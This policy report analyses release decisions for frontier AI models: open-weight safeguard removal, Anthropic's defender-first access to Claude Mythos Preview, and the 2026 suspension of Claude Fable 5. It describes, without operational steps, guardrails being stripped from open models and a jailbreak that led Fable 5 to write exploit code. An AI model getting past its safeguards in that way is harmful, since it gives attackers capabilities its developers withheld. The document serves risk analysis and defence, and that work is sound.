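The most modest remedy is for developers to state which baseline they use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that they do not consistently say whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. Ziosi and colleagues likewise see no baseline that organisations share. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises the question of whether a company's own earlier models belong in the baseline. If they do, a company can make its next release look safer by publishing a dangerous model now.

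A stronger remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from the risk without any language models, which it estimates from past frequencies, case studies and expert opinion. In the example, a limit of 25 attacks above the original 100 would allow the first four releases and block the fifth, which would bring the total to 127.6. The fifth developer could fairly complain that its model was no worse than the first, so a fixed limit also needs a rule for dividing the permitted risk among developers. Estimates of the risk in a world without AI will also become more speculative over time.

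Regulators could instead scale the amount of testing. Tse and colleagues propose the most intensive evaluation for open models that exceed the closed frontier, standard evaluation for those that match it, and lighter measures for those well below it. This is practical, but its baseline also moves. If closed models improve quickly, a model that would have needed the heaviest testing one year may qualify for the lightest a year or two later, even though it is no less dangerous.

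It would be sensible to report both figures. A developer can use the risk added beyond what is already available to judge what withholding would achieve, and a government can use the total above a fixed baseline to judge whether the releases together have gone too far. Stelling and colleagues marked down Google DeepMind's safety framework for allowing the company to justify deployment by comparing its marginal risk with competitors'. Reporting the total would at least make such a justification easier to challenge.

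### How long safeguards last

The case for testing the worst version of a model depends on how easily people can produce that version. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports tests that the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice ran in May 2026 on models with their safeguards removed. The Financial Times removed the protections of Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes without specialist hardware. Altered models responded to requests involving biological weapons, malware and child exploitation.

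The creator of the software the newspaper used said people had made more than 3,500 altered models with it and downloaded them 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These figures are his own, and downloads don't measure misuse. The tests showed that altered models would answer, but did not show whether the answers would work.

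Researchers have found the same weakness more systematically. University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that the university's engineers and the non-profit FAR.AI defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested. Hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss have appeared since its release. Refusal training may still discourage casual misuse, an effect that a welfare model in the Kimi K3 case includes, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to stop anyone determined.

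Filtering dangerous material out of the training data protects a model for longer than earlier safeguards, which failed within several hundred steps of hostile retraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on some 300 million tokens, or pieces of words, of threat-related text. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

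The method has limits. Users could still supply the missing information, and none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that both supplied it and retrained the model. The models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters compared with gpt-oss-120b's 117 billion, and the researchers had not tried to make them competitive.

OpenAI's result was less encouraging. It had filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. The two results are compatible, because using less data on a subject is a much weaker measure than removing its dangerous parts. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a model without such knowledge might fail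 to recognise malicious use.

If safeguards fail this quickly, the decision to publish has to rest mainly on what the model can do without them. Google and Meta seem to accept this. Google told the newspaper that removing safeguards was a known problem for all open models and that it evaluated its own models rigorously before launch. A person close to Meta said the company did not publish models it considered a catastrophic risk unless it found sufficient mitigations.

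### What can still be repaired

A developer that finds a flaw after publishing a model's weights can release a better version, but attackers can keep the old one. Users can also fix flaws themselves. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss was worse than o4-mini at following an operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. OpenAI pointed out that developers could train their own copies to resist the attacks they encountered. A small clinic probably couldn't do this, though a hospital with a capable technical team could.

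The developer can also warn the companies that distribute or run the model. Kapoor and colleagues note that a download site can stop offering the weights, and that a company hosting the model knows which model its customers use and may be able to monitor them. NTIA observed that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal requests have more effect. Such requests would do little about a small model running on somebody's laptop.

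Hosts may also disagree about what to remove. The software-sharing site GitHub told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows code that someone could use to develop malware, because such code is useful for education and security research. Kapoor and colleagues think it is too late to stop general image models from spreading, but feasible to act against versions tailored to making fake sexual images and against the distribution of those images.

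The remaining option is to strengthen the defenses of potential victims. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace, and called for broader investment in resilience to biological and cyber threats. Özcan and colleagues suggest stricter security standards for power grids and closer screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A laboratory that screens its orders can refuse a dangerous one whichever model the customer used, including an altered copy that the developer cannot recall or repair.

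## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026: giving defenders access first

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give some defenders time to strengthen their defences by letting them use its model Claude Mythos Preview while keeping it from the public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and at writing exploits, the programs or inputs that turn a flaw into an attack.

### Who was admitted

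*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, lists eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the hosted model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws.

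Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

Anthropic said it gave defenders access first mainly because it believed that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that others, some perhaps less careful about who used their models, would soon have similar ones. One flaw the model found had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

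The company did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It hoped to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, so the end of the defenders' head start depended on those safeguards rather than on a set date.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, supplied independent evidence of the danger. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according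 to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. Many hospitals and town halls probably have networks like that.

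### Found and fixed

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had the clearest success. Its *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla's earlier work with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. The two searches were not a controlled comparison, so Mythos Preview may not account for the whole difference.

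Six weeks into the programme, Anthropic reported in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Outsiders could not check most of them because publishing the details before users had installed a fix would have helped attackers.

More information is available about open-source software, which Anthropic searched itself. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) copied the first published totals to a security mailing list in May. Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

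| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6.1% | 12.4% |

These figures cover Mythos Preview and other Claude models. The 5,087 reports came from a pool of 37,966 possible flaws, most of which nobody outside Anthropic had examined. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% of those real, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that "real" includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainer does not intend to fix.

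Anthropic said the number of patches in May was small partly because many reports were recent and maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing them. But it also admitted that the model was adding work to an overloaded system. Some maintainers, often volunteers, had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

Business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on general sale, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic said they were fast largely because they were fixing their own code. Their flaws may also have been easier to fix. Even so, many defenders seem to have been limited mainly by a shortage of people who could repair software, and early access to a better model does not provide more of them.

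In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, checked Anthropic's published record after nearly five months. He found only 202 fixed flaws in the detailed ledger, although the dashboard showed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. Garrity still thought AI tools were extremely useful for finding flaws, but he complained that the published figures were inconsistent.

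### Outside the programme

On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. It acknowledged that the first group had included few organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, so the roughly 200 participants were at most about one in a thousand of that number.

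Such a small group can protect many people outside it. Anthropic estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When one of these organisations fixes widely used software, its customers benefit without seeing the model. But other organisations' searches won't find a mistake in how a hospital set up its own network, which is close to the kind of network the AI Security Institute tested.

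Outside critics mainly objected that they had to take Anthropic's word for the programme's success. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic withheld the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. In May he had good grounds for these complaints. His claim about Mythos is harder to assess, because the institute's tests favoured Mythos but measured attacks on networks, which involve much more than finding flaws.

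Choosing partners also has commercial effects. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and a competitor without the model could fairly object to their advantage. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for such work, which would at least prevent one company from deciding which firms get that advantage. In October it opened a wider scheme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access, and moved the existing partners into it. The partners' access still depended on permission. Access to the successor model, Mythos 5, was suspended in June at the US government's insistence.

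### A custom borrowed from software security

Defender-first access resembles coordinated vulnerability disclosure, also called responsible disclosure. OpenAI had compared its handling of GPT-2 to the same practice. Researchers who report a flaw to the software's maker usually publish it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. The delay gives the maker time to write a fix and users time to install it, while the deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry. Anthropic's policy shortens the target to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. If a maintainer has not replied after 15 days, the company aims to bring in an outside coordinator.

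With defender-first access, the developer withholds a model instead of the details of one flaw. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue that disclosure works only if attackers do not already know about the flaw, are unlikely to rediscover it before the maker can patch it, and need a fairly long time to turn a published patch into an exploit. Since a patch changes the faulty code, comparing the old and new versions often exposes the flaw. AI models speed up both rediscovery and this comparison, so the developer's decision about who gets the model now provides some of the protection that secrecy about the flaw used to provide.

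Different groups are already finding the same software flaws. VulnCheck describes a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that another company, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. AISLE was trying to help, but an attacker could have found the same flaw.

The comparison with disclosure stops holding when the delay ends. A patch removes a known flaw from every machine that installs it, but attackers who get the model can use it to find other flaws, in software that nobody searched during the head start or that was written later. Exclusive access can let defenders clear a backlog of old flaws, but they then have to keep searching for as long as attackers do.

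### The attacker's shorter route

After finding a flaw, an attacker only has to build one working exploit, while a defender has to write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Skipping the tests would be quicker, but a bad patch can break a hospital's software as badly as an attack would.

Landolt and colleagues treat this race as a three-player game. The laboratory moves first by announcing a window of *W* weeks. Defenders get the new model immediately, while attackers keep using the previous one until the window closes. A window of zero is a public release. The laboratory can also withhold the model from both sides.

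Defenders and attackers then compete over a small number of flaws for up to 48 weeks. Each side makes one move a week, such as looking for a flaw or testing a patch, and the move succeeds with a probability that depends on the side's model. Once attackers have a working exploit, they can use it every week, but the damage shrinks as more users install the patch. The researchers solve the game by working out the best moves in the last week, then in the week before, and so on back to the start.

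The laboratory chooses the window with the highest value of

U(W) = D(W) − c × W

D(W) is the defenders' welfare, which is negative because it mostly measures the damage they suffer. The constant *c* is the loss from each week of delay. One unit is the damage from a week of attacks through a flaw that no user has patched.

Nobody has measured how often each model would succeed in a given week. Landolt and colleagues therefore asked a panel of five simulated experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, to estimate the rates from test results and other published evidence. All five were the same language model, GPT-5.1, playing different roles. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the average estimates were:

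| Weekly chance of success | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Building an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Writing a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Testing a patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

A step that succeeds with probability *p* each week takes 1/*p* weeks on average. An attacker with Mythos Preview therefore needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks, to have a working exploit. A defender needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37, plus a week to ship the patch, or about 10.2 weeks. The same sums for each release option give:

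| Release | Defender ships a patch | Attacker has an exploit | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides get Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Only the defender gets it | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |
| Nobody gets it | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |

This simplified calculation covers one flaw and leaves out the attacker's option of working backwards from the patch, but it shows why the gap between the two sides matters more than how good their models are. Giving both sides the better model speeds up both, but it speeds up the attacker more. If both sides had the much weaker GPT-4o, the panel's estimates would put the defender ahead, at about 35 weeks to the attacker's 39.

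Landolt and colleagues assume that about 11% of users install a patch each week, based on an industry average of 63 days to fix a flaw. At that rate, with a lead of only 1.5 weeks, roughly five users in six are still exposed when the attacker's exploit is ready.

### What the game recommends

In the full game, upgrading both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changes the defenders' welfare, which goes from −13.79 to −13.22. If defenders have Mythos Preview and attackers keep Opus 4.6, the defenders' welfare rises to −9.47.

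With two flaws and a delay penalty of 0.05 a week, the laboratory's best window is about 24 weeks. Compared with public release, this window raises the defenders' welfare by 3.48 and incurs a delay penalty of 24 × 0.05 = 1.2, for a net gain of about 2.3. The frequency of attacks falls from 0.34 to 0.27.

Landolt and colleagues also varied the panel's estimates at random, 150 times for each of four model upgrades. Some period of defender-first access was best in 80% to 95% of the trials. The result was most consistent for the upgrade to Mythos Preview.

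The 168-day figure is much less reliable than the finding that going first is an advantage. Landolt and colleagues chose the penalty for delay themselves because no public data exist, and they warn against treating the window as a precise duration. With one flaw instead of two, the best window is only 84 days. The game handles at most three flaws, but Mythos Preview found thousands, and nobody knows how the best window changes at that scale.

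The panel may also make the estimates look more certain than they are. One model played all five roles, so they probably share many mistakes that five people with different training might not. Varying the estimates by the amount the roles disagreed will not reveal an error common to all five.

Other simplifications in the game bias its results in different directions. Defenders can see exactly how far each attacker has got, which makes them look more capable than they really are. Attackers care only about causing damage and ignore their own costs, which makes them more dangerous than most real attackers.

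The assumption that most favours a delay is that attackers cannot get the new model, or anything as good, until the laboratory lets them. Under that assumption, a head start for defenders is almost certain to help, and only the disadvantages of delay count against it. Real attackers might steal the model or use a rival laboratory's. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between laboratories for later work.

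### The chance of finishing before the window closes

Commey, whose wider model of release belongs to the Kimi K3 case, allows for attackers who find a substitute, meaning another model or route that gives them a comparable capability. Defenders benefit from the window only if they put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The chance that they do is

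P = m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t))

Here *m* is the defenders' deployment rate, *s* is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and *t* is the length of the window in years. Deployment takes 1/*m* years on average, and finding a substitute takes 1/*s*. The fraction m/(m + s) is the chance that defenders would finish first if the window never closed. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side has finished by the time the window closes.

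Suppose m = 2.5, s = 0.95 and t = 0.5. Defenders need almost five months on average, attackers need nearly thirteen, and the window lasts six.

P = 2.5/3.45 × (1 − e^(−1.725)) = 0.725 × 0.822 ≈ 0.60

Now suppose m = 0.5, s = 4 and t = 1. The window is twice as long, but defenders need two years on average and attackers only three months.

P = 0.5/4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)) = 0.111 × 0.989 ≈ 0.11

Extending this window would achieve almost nothing, because the chance would be only one in nine even if the window never closed. In the first case, doubling the window to a year raises the chance from 0.60 to 0.70, while keeping the window at six months and doubling the speed of deployment raises it to 0.80. A developer with money to spend on a head start may therefore do better to pay for maintainers than to delay the release further.

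Commey's rates are illustrations, not estimates. Anthropic's totals give a rough idea of how optimistic the first case is for open-source software. If all 629 flaws patched by 2 November were among the 1,596 reported by 22 May, then 39% of those reported flaws had a patch 164 days later, which corresponds to a deployment rate of about 1.1 a year. At that rate, with the other figures from the first case unchanged, P falls to about 0.34.

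Even 0.34 is probably too high, since some of the 629 patches must have been for flaws reported later, and a patch protects only users who install it. Unannounced patches and duplicate reports, however, would raise the figure. Mozilla, which controls both its code and its release schedule, would have a much higher rate than a volunteer maintainer with a backlog of reports.

The formula describes one typical deployment and leaves out how many people that deployment protects. A partner might be almost certain to finish in time but protect only itself. The formula also assumes that the two times are independent. If a partner leaked the model, attackers would have it while slower defenders were still testing patches.

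### Evidence of protection

The number of flaws found or patched cannot show that the early-access window protected anyone. A lack of attacks is weak evidence of protection, because attackers may not have tried.

Comparing dates would give better evidence. For each flaw, Anthropic and its partners could record when they found it, when the maintainer released a patch and when most users had installed it. They would also need to estimate when attackers could first have found the flaw without Mythos Preview. Testers could do this by running widely available models, in order of release, on the unpatched software until one found the flaw. If most users had installed the patch before that model's release, they had a head start. If the model was already available when Project Glasswing began, exclusive access to Mythos Preview gave defenders little advantage.

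Investigators would also have to work out which flaws defenders would have fixed without the programme. The 18 flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them should not count as its successes. Comparing the April partners with those who joined in June could help, if both groups published how many attacks succeeded between those dates. Anthropic did not choose the groups at random, however, so any difference between them might not be due to early access.

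Commey recommends tying an early-access window to milestones such as tested patches, protected systems and help for organisations that could not otherwise ship a fix. The developer would then end or extend the window depending on what defenders had done, which would make the release date less predictable for everyone else.

Firefox would be a good place to start, since Mozilla shipped the 271 fixes on a known date and can estimate how quickly people updated. Testers could give Firefox 149 to each newly published open-weight model and count how many of the 271 flaws it found and could exploit. Attackers could by then have used those flaws against anyone who had not updated.

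## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026: recall and dependence

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public Mythos-class model it had hoped in April to offer. Three days later it switched the model off because of a US government order, and the model stayed off for almost 19 days. Anthropic could stop it everywhere in one evening because users reached it through hosted access. That power protects people if a model is dangerous, but using it takes the model away from users whether or not it is dangerous.

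### The order and the shutdown

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was open only to a small number of trusted Project Glasswing partners.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred foreign nationals from both models, whether they lived in the United States or abroad. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department, and calls it the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

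CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. The order took effect at once and covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

### What was wrong with the model

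Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company also disputed the danger. In its tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every other model it tried could produce the same exploit code. The US government had helped test the safeguards before launch, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

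Anthropic objected to the standard as well as the facts. It argued that no developer could release a new model if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a product. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching these conclusions. Officials may also have had another reason for the order. Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* relays reports that the White House feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, and that foreigners might copy the model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic's tests, which showed that weaker models could find the same flaws, don't address whether anyone was copying this one. However, the main technical change before the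 model's return was a better filter for cybersecurity requests, which would do little against distillation. This suggests that the jailbreak was at least a large part of the reason for the order.

### The terms of return

The government restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

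Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic reports that it stops the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, adding to the many probably innocent requests that Anthropic already blocked as a safety margin. Fixing a weakness that Anthropic considered minor therefore interrupted programmers more often.

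The company also promised to give government partners earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks to officials quickly, and to dedicate staff and computing power to joint research. It described these as voluntary commitments that extended existing work, under an American testing framework that was still being developed. It is hard to know whether the company could have got its model back without them.

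### Judging how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of any agreed measure of a jailbreak's severity. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting one that scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already widely available.
- Breadth is the number of different attack tasks it works for.
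- Ease of weaponisation is how little skilled effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily someone can get hold of the technique.

Capability gain is similar to marginal risk, so the scale has the same problem of a moving baseline. A given jailbreak will score lower once weaker models catch up.

Anthropic's June proposal did not explain how to combine the scores, and averaging them would be a mistake. A comparison of two invented jailbreaks, with scores assumed to run from 0 to 10, can show why.

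| | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak A | 0 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 4.75 |
| Jailbreak B | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 4.75 |

Anyone can find and use A, but it gives an attacker nothing they could not get elsewhere. B is difficult, but it would let a skilled group do many new things. Ease matters only if there is some capability gain, so these criteria lack the preferential independence that an additive value model needs. Multiplying the average of the other three scores by the capability gain would at least give A a 0. Showing all four scores is better still, for the same reason that CERT/CC preferred the separate CVSS answers to the total.

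According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique was much more like A than B. It amounted to asking the model to read a piece of software and fix it, which defenders do every day.

Like a CVSS score, the criteria also leave out the downsides of the response, so they won't help anyone choose between a new filter and a worldwide shutdown.

### One switch, two criteria

The case for the shutdown starts from what officials could know on the evening of 12 June. They had a report that people could get past the safeguards on a model that Anthropic considered better at hacking than any other. Nobody could be sure how far the weakness went without an investigation, and Anthropic admits that attackers will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Because the model was hosted, Anthropic could stop it during the investigation and then repair it for everyone, which would have been impossible with published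 weights. Even if the alarm was false, users only lost access to the newest model for a few weeks, whereas ignoring a real weakness might have done permanent damage.

To illustrate the strength of this argument with invented numbers, suppose users lose 1 unit of value for each day without the model, or 19 units over the whole suspension. If a serious weakness would have caused 1,000 units of damage in that time, switching the model off is worthwhile whenever the chance of such a weakness is above 1.9% (19/1,000), so officials would need hardly any evidence to justify it.

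If attackers could have done 95% of that damage with other models, the suspension would prevent only 50 units, and the chance would have to be above 38% (19/50) to justify it. If officials had finished their review in three days, a chance above 6% (3/50) would have been enough. Anthropic said on the first evening that other public models could find the same flaws, so a first comparison evidently did not need 19 days. The decision to suspend is therefore easier to defend than the length of the suspension.

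Users abroad complained that they had not been consulted and could not appeal, and that their own elected governments could not restore the service. This complaint would stand even if the US government had been right about the danger. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) reported that Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, said British researchers, companies and hospitals had been studying or testing the model when a foreign government switched it off. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that the order also cut off ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and that the EU had to negotiate with the White House to get access back.

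The order also treated every foreigner as a possible threat. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, replied that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026).

The immediate damage was probably modest, because the model had been public for only three days and its predecessors still worked. A similar order against a model that hospitals had relied on for a year would do far more harm. Customers have to plan for that possibility, even though this suspension ended well. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that until Congress acts, American developers' flagship products can be suspended with little warning.

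Both arguments are sound, and they concern the same power to switch off a model. An analyst should therefore enter that power twice, as a benefit under correctability and as a drawback under sovereignty. This isn't double counting, because the people it protects are often not the people it cuts off. A single criterion called "control" would let the benefit and the drawback cancel out before anyone had weighed them.

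Anthropic switched Claude Fable 5 off against its own judgement. Anyone who can give the developer orders also has power over the model, so customers have to trust the US government as well as Anthropic.

Developers can reduce the conflict by building finer controls. The new classifier, for example, blocks a single kind of request and sends it to an older model while everything else continues. If Anthropic could have installed such a filter within hours, a shutdown over the jailbreak alone would have been hard to justify. But no filter for dangerous requests could have satisfied an order about nationality. To satisfy that order with a finer control, Anthropic would have needed to check every user's identity, which would have reduced their privacy.

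### Five criteria for sovereignty

Nobody can score an option on sovereignty as such. Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's National Centre for Scientific Research, cites work that calls it a "contested and negotiated concept", in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. Breaking it into five criteria makes it easier to handle:

- Continuity of access is how long an organisation could go on using its present version if the supplier stopped serving it.
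- Control of data is how far it can keep outsiders from seeing what it sends to the model.
- Power to modify is how freely it can change the model.
- Jurisdiction is how far the organisation's own government, and no other, makes the rules for its use of the model.
- Freedom from a single supplier is how easily it could get hosting, support and later versions elsewhere.

A European hospital group with its own servers and a capable technical team could use an American model through hosted access, keep a local copy of it under a contract with the developer, or run open weights. The scores below are rough judgements, and 100 is the best score.

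| Criterion | Hosted access | Local copy under contract | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity of access | 10 | 60 | 95 |
| Control of data | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| Power to modify | 20 | 50 | 90 |
| Jurisdiction | 10 | 50 | 80 |
| Freedom from a single supplier | 20 | 30 | 70 |

Hosted access scores low on continuity because of the June suspension. It also scores low on data because Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers' data to be kept for 30 days, which helps it investigate jailbreaks. Another provider could do better on data. Mistral, a French developer, lets customers choose the region where it processes their requests, though some data may still leave that region.

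A local copy of a model keeps working if the connection to the supplier fails, and patient records stay in the building. But Sacra's *Mistral Pivoting to Sovereign Platform* describes annual licences for models that customers run on their own machines, and a supplier can decline to renew a licence or forbid changes to the model. American rules can also apply to a product abroad. The Dong-Ilbo's *Who controls access to AI?* (2026) notes that when the United States restricted trade with the Chinese company Huawei in 2019, even companies in allied countries had to comply.

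Nobody can withdraw open weights that the hospital has already downloaded. They score below 100 on jurisdiction because the hospital still needs foreign chips, and below 100 on freedom from a single supplier because the hospital may have to wait for the same developer's next model.

With equal weights on the criteria, the averages are 18, 56 and 85. Open weights score at least as high as the other options on every criterion, so changing the criterion weights hardly affects the ranking, but it greatly affects the size of the advantage. A hospital that cares only about keeping patient records private gains nothing by moving from a contract to open weights, while a ministry that fears a foreign order gains 35 points on continuity and 30 on jurisdiction. Those two criteria overlap, so the ministry should count the risk of a cut-off under continuity and other risks, such as foreign demands for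 its data, under jurisdiction.

A developer that doesn't want to publish its weights could therefore satisfy many customers with contracts. However, it would lose some of its ability to correct the model, and a thief would need to steal only one customer's copy to spread the model irreversibly.

The scores also depend on who is choosing. A small clinic without servers would have to pay a cloud company to run the open model. If that company is American, the model's scores might fall from 90 to 40 for control of data and from 80 to 30 for jurisdiction, which would lower its average to 65. The clinic could still move the model to another host, which it could not do with Fable 5.

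### How governments and firms responded

European politicians quickly called for AI sovereignty. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, lists calls from Gabriel Attal in the French centre to Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders on the far right. The European Commission was more restrained. According to The Decoder, its spokesman told Euronews that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners. The Commission had published proposals on technological sovereignty ten days before the shutdown. DigiconAsia judged that the episode strengthened officials who wanted binding rules.

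In South Korea, The Dong-A Ilbo advised going beyond building national models by using several models from more than one country and becoming a supplier that others cannot do without, as the Netherlands has through ASML, which makes chipmaking machines.

In September EU leaders favoured building applications on foreign models over pursuing the most advanced models themselves, but this consensus did not last long. Germany's government then announced a plan to become a "sovereign AI nation" by 2030 and to help establish at least three leading European laboratories, according to DCNews' *CEO-ul unei companii AI avertizează*.

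Businesses reacted less strongly than politicians. Musiani thought most European businesses still valued performance and productivity over full sovereignty. The German search engine Ecosia switched from Mistral's models to Chinese ones, which its chief executive said worked better and halved its costs. This exchanged one foreign dependence for another, though the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that American export controls cannot reach such models.

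Estimates of the cost of sovereignty differ widely. ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* cites research for the trade body CCIA Europe that estimates the cost to the EU at €115 billion over ten years, more than six times the EU's own upper estimate of €18 billion. CCIA's members are mostly American companies, which would lose business if Europe bought its own products.

### Mistral Large 4

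Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, used the suspension to argue that Europe needs its own advanced models. He wrote that access had returned but "nobody asked our opinion". He was also selling an alternative. On 6 October Mistral offered a hosted preview of Mistral Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters. Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's new model* (2026) described the company as betting that European sovereignty would win it customers.

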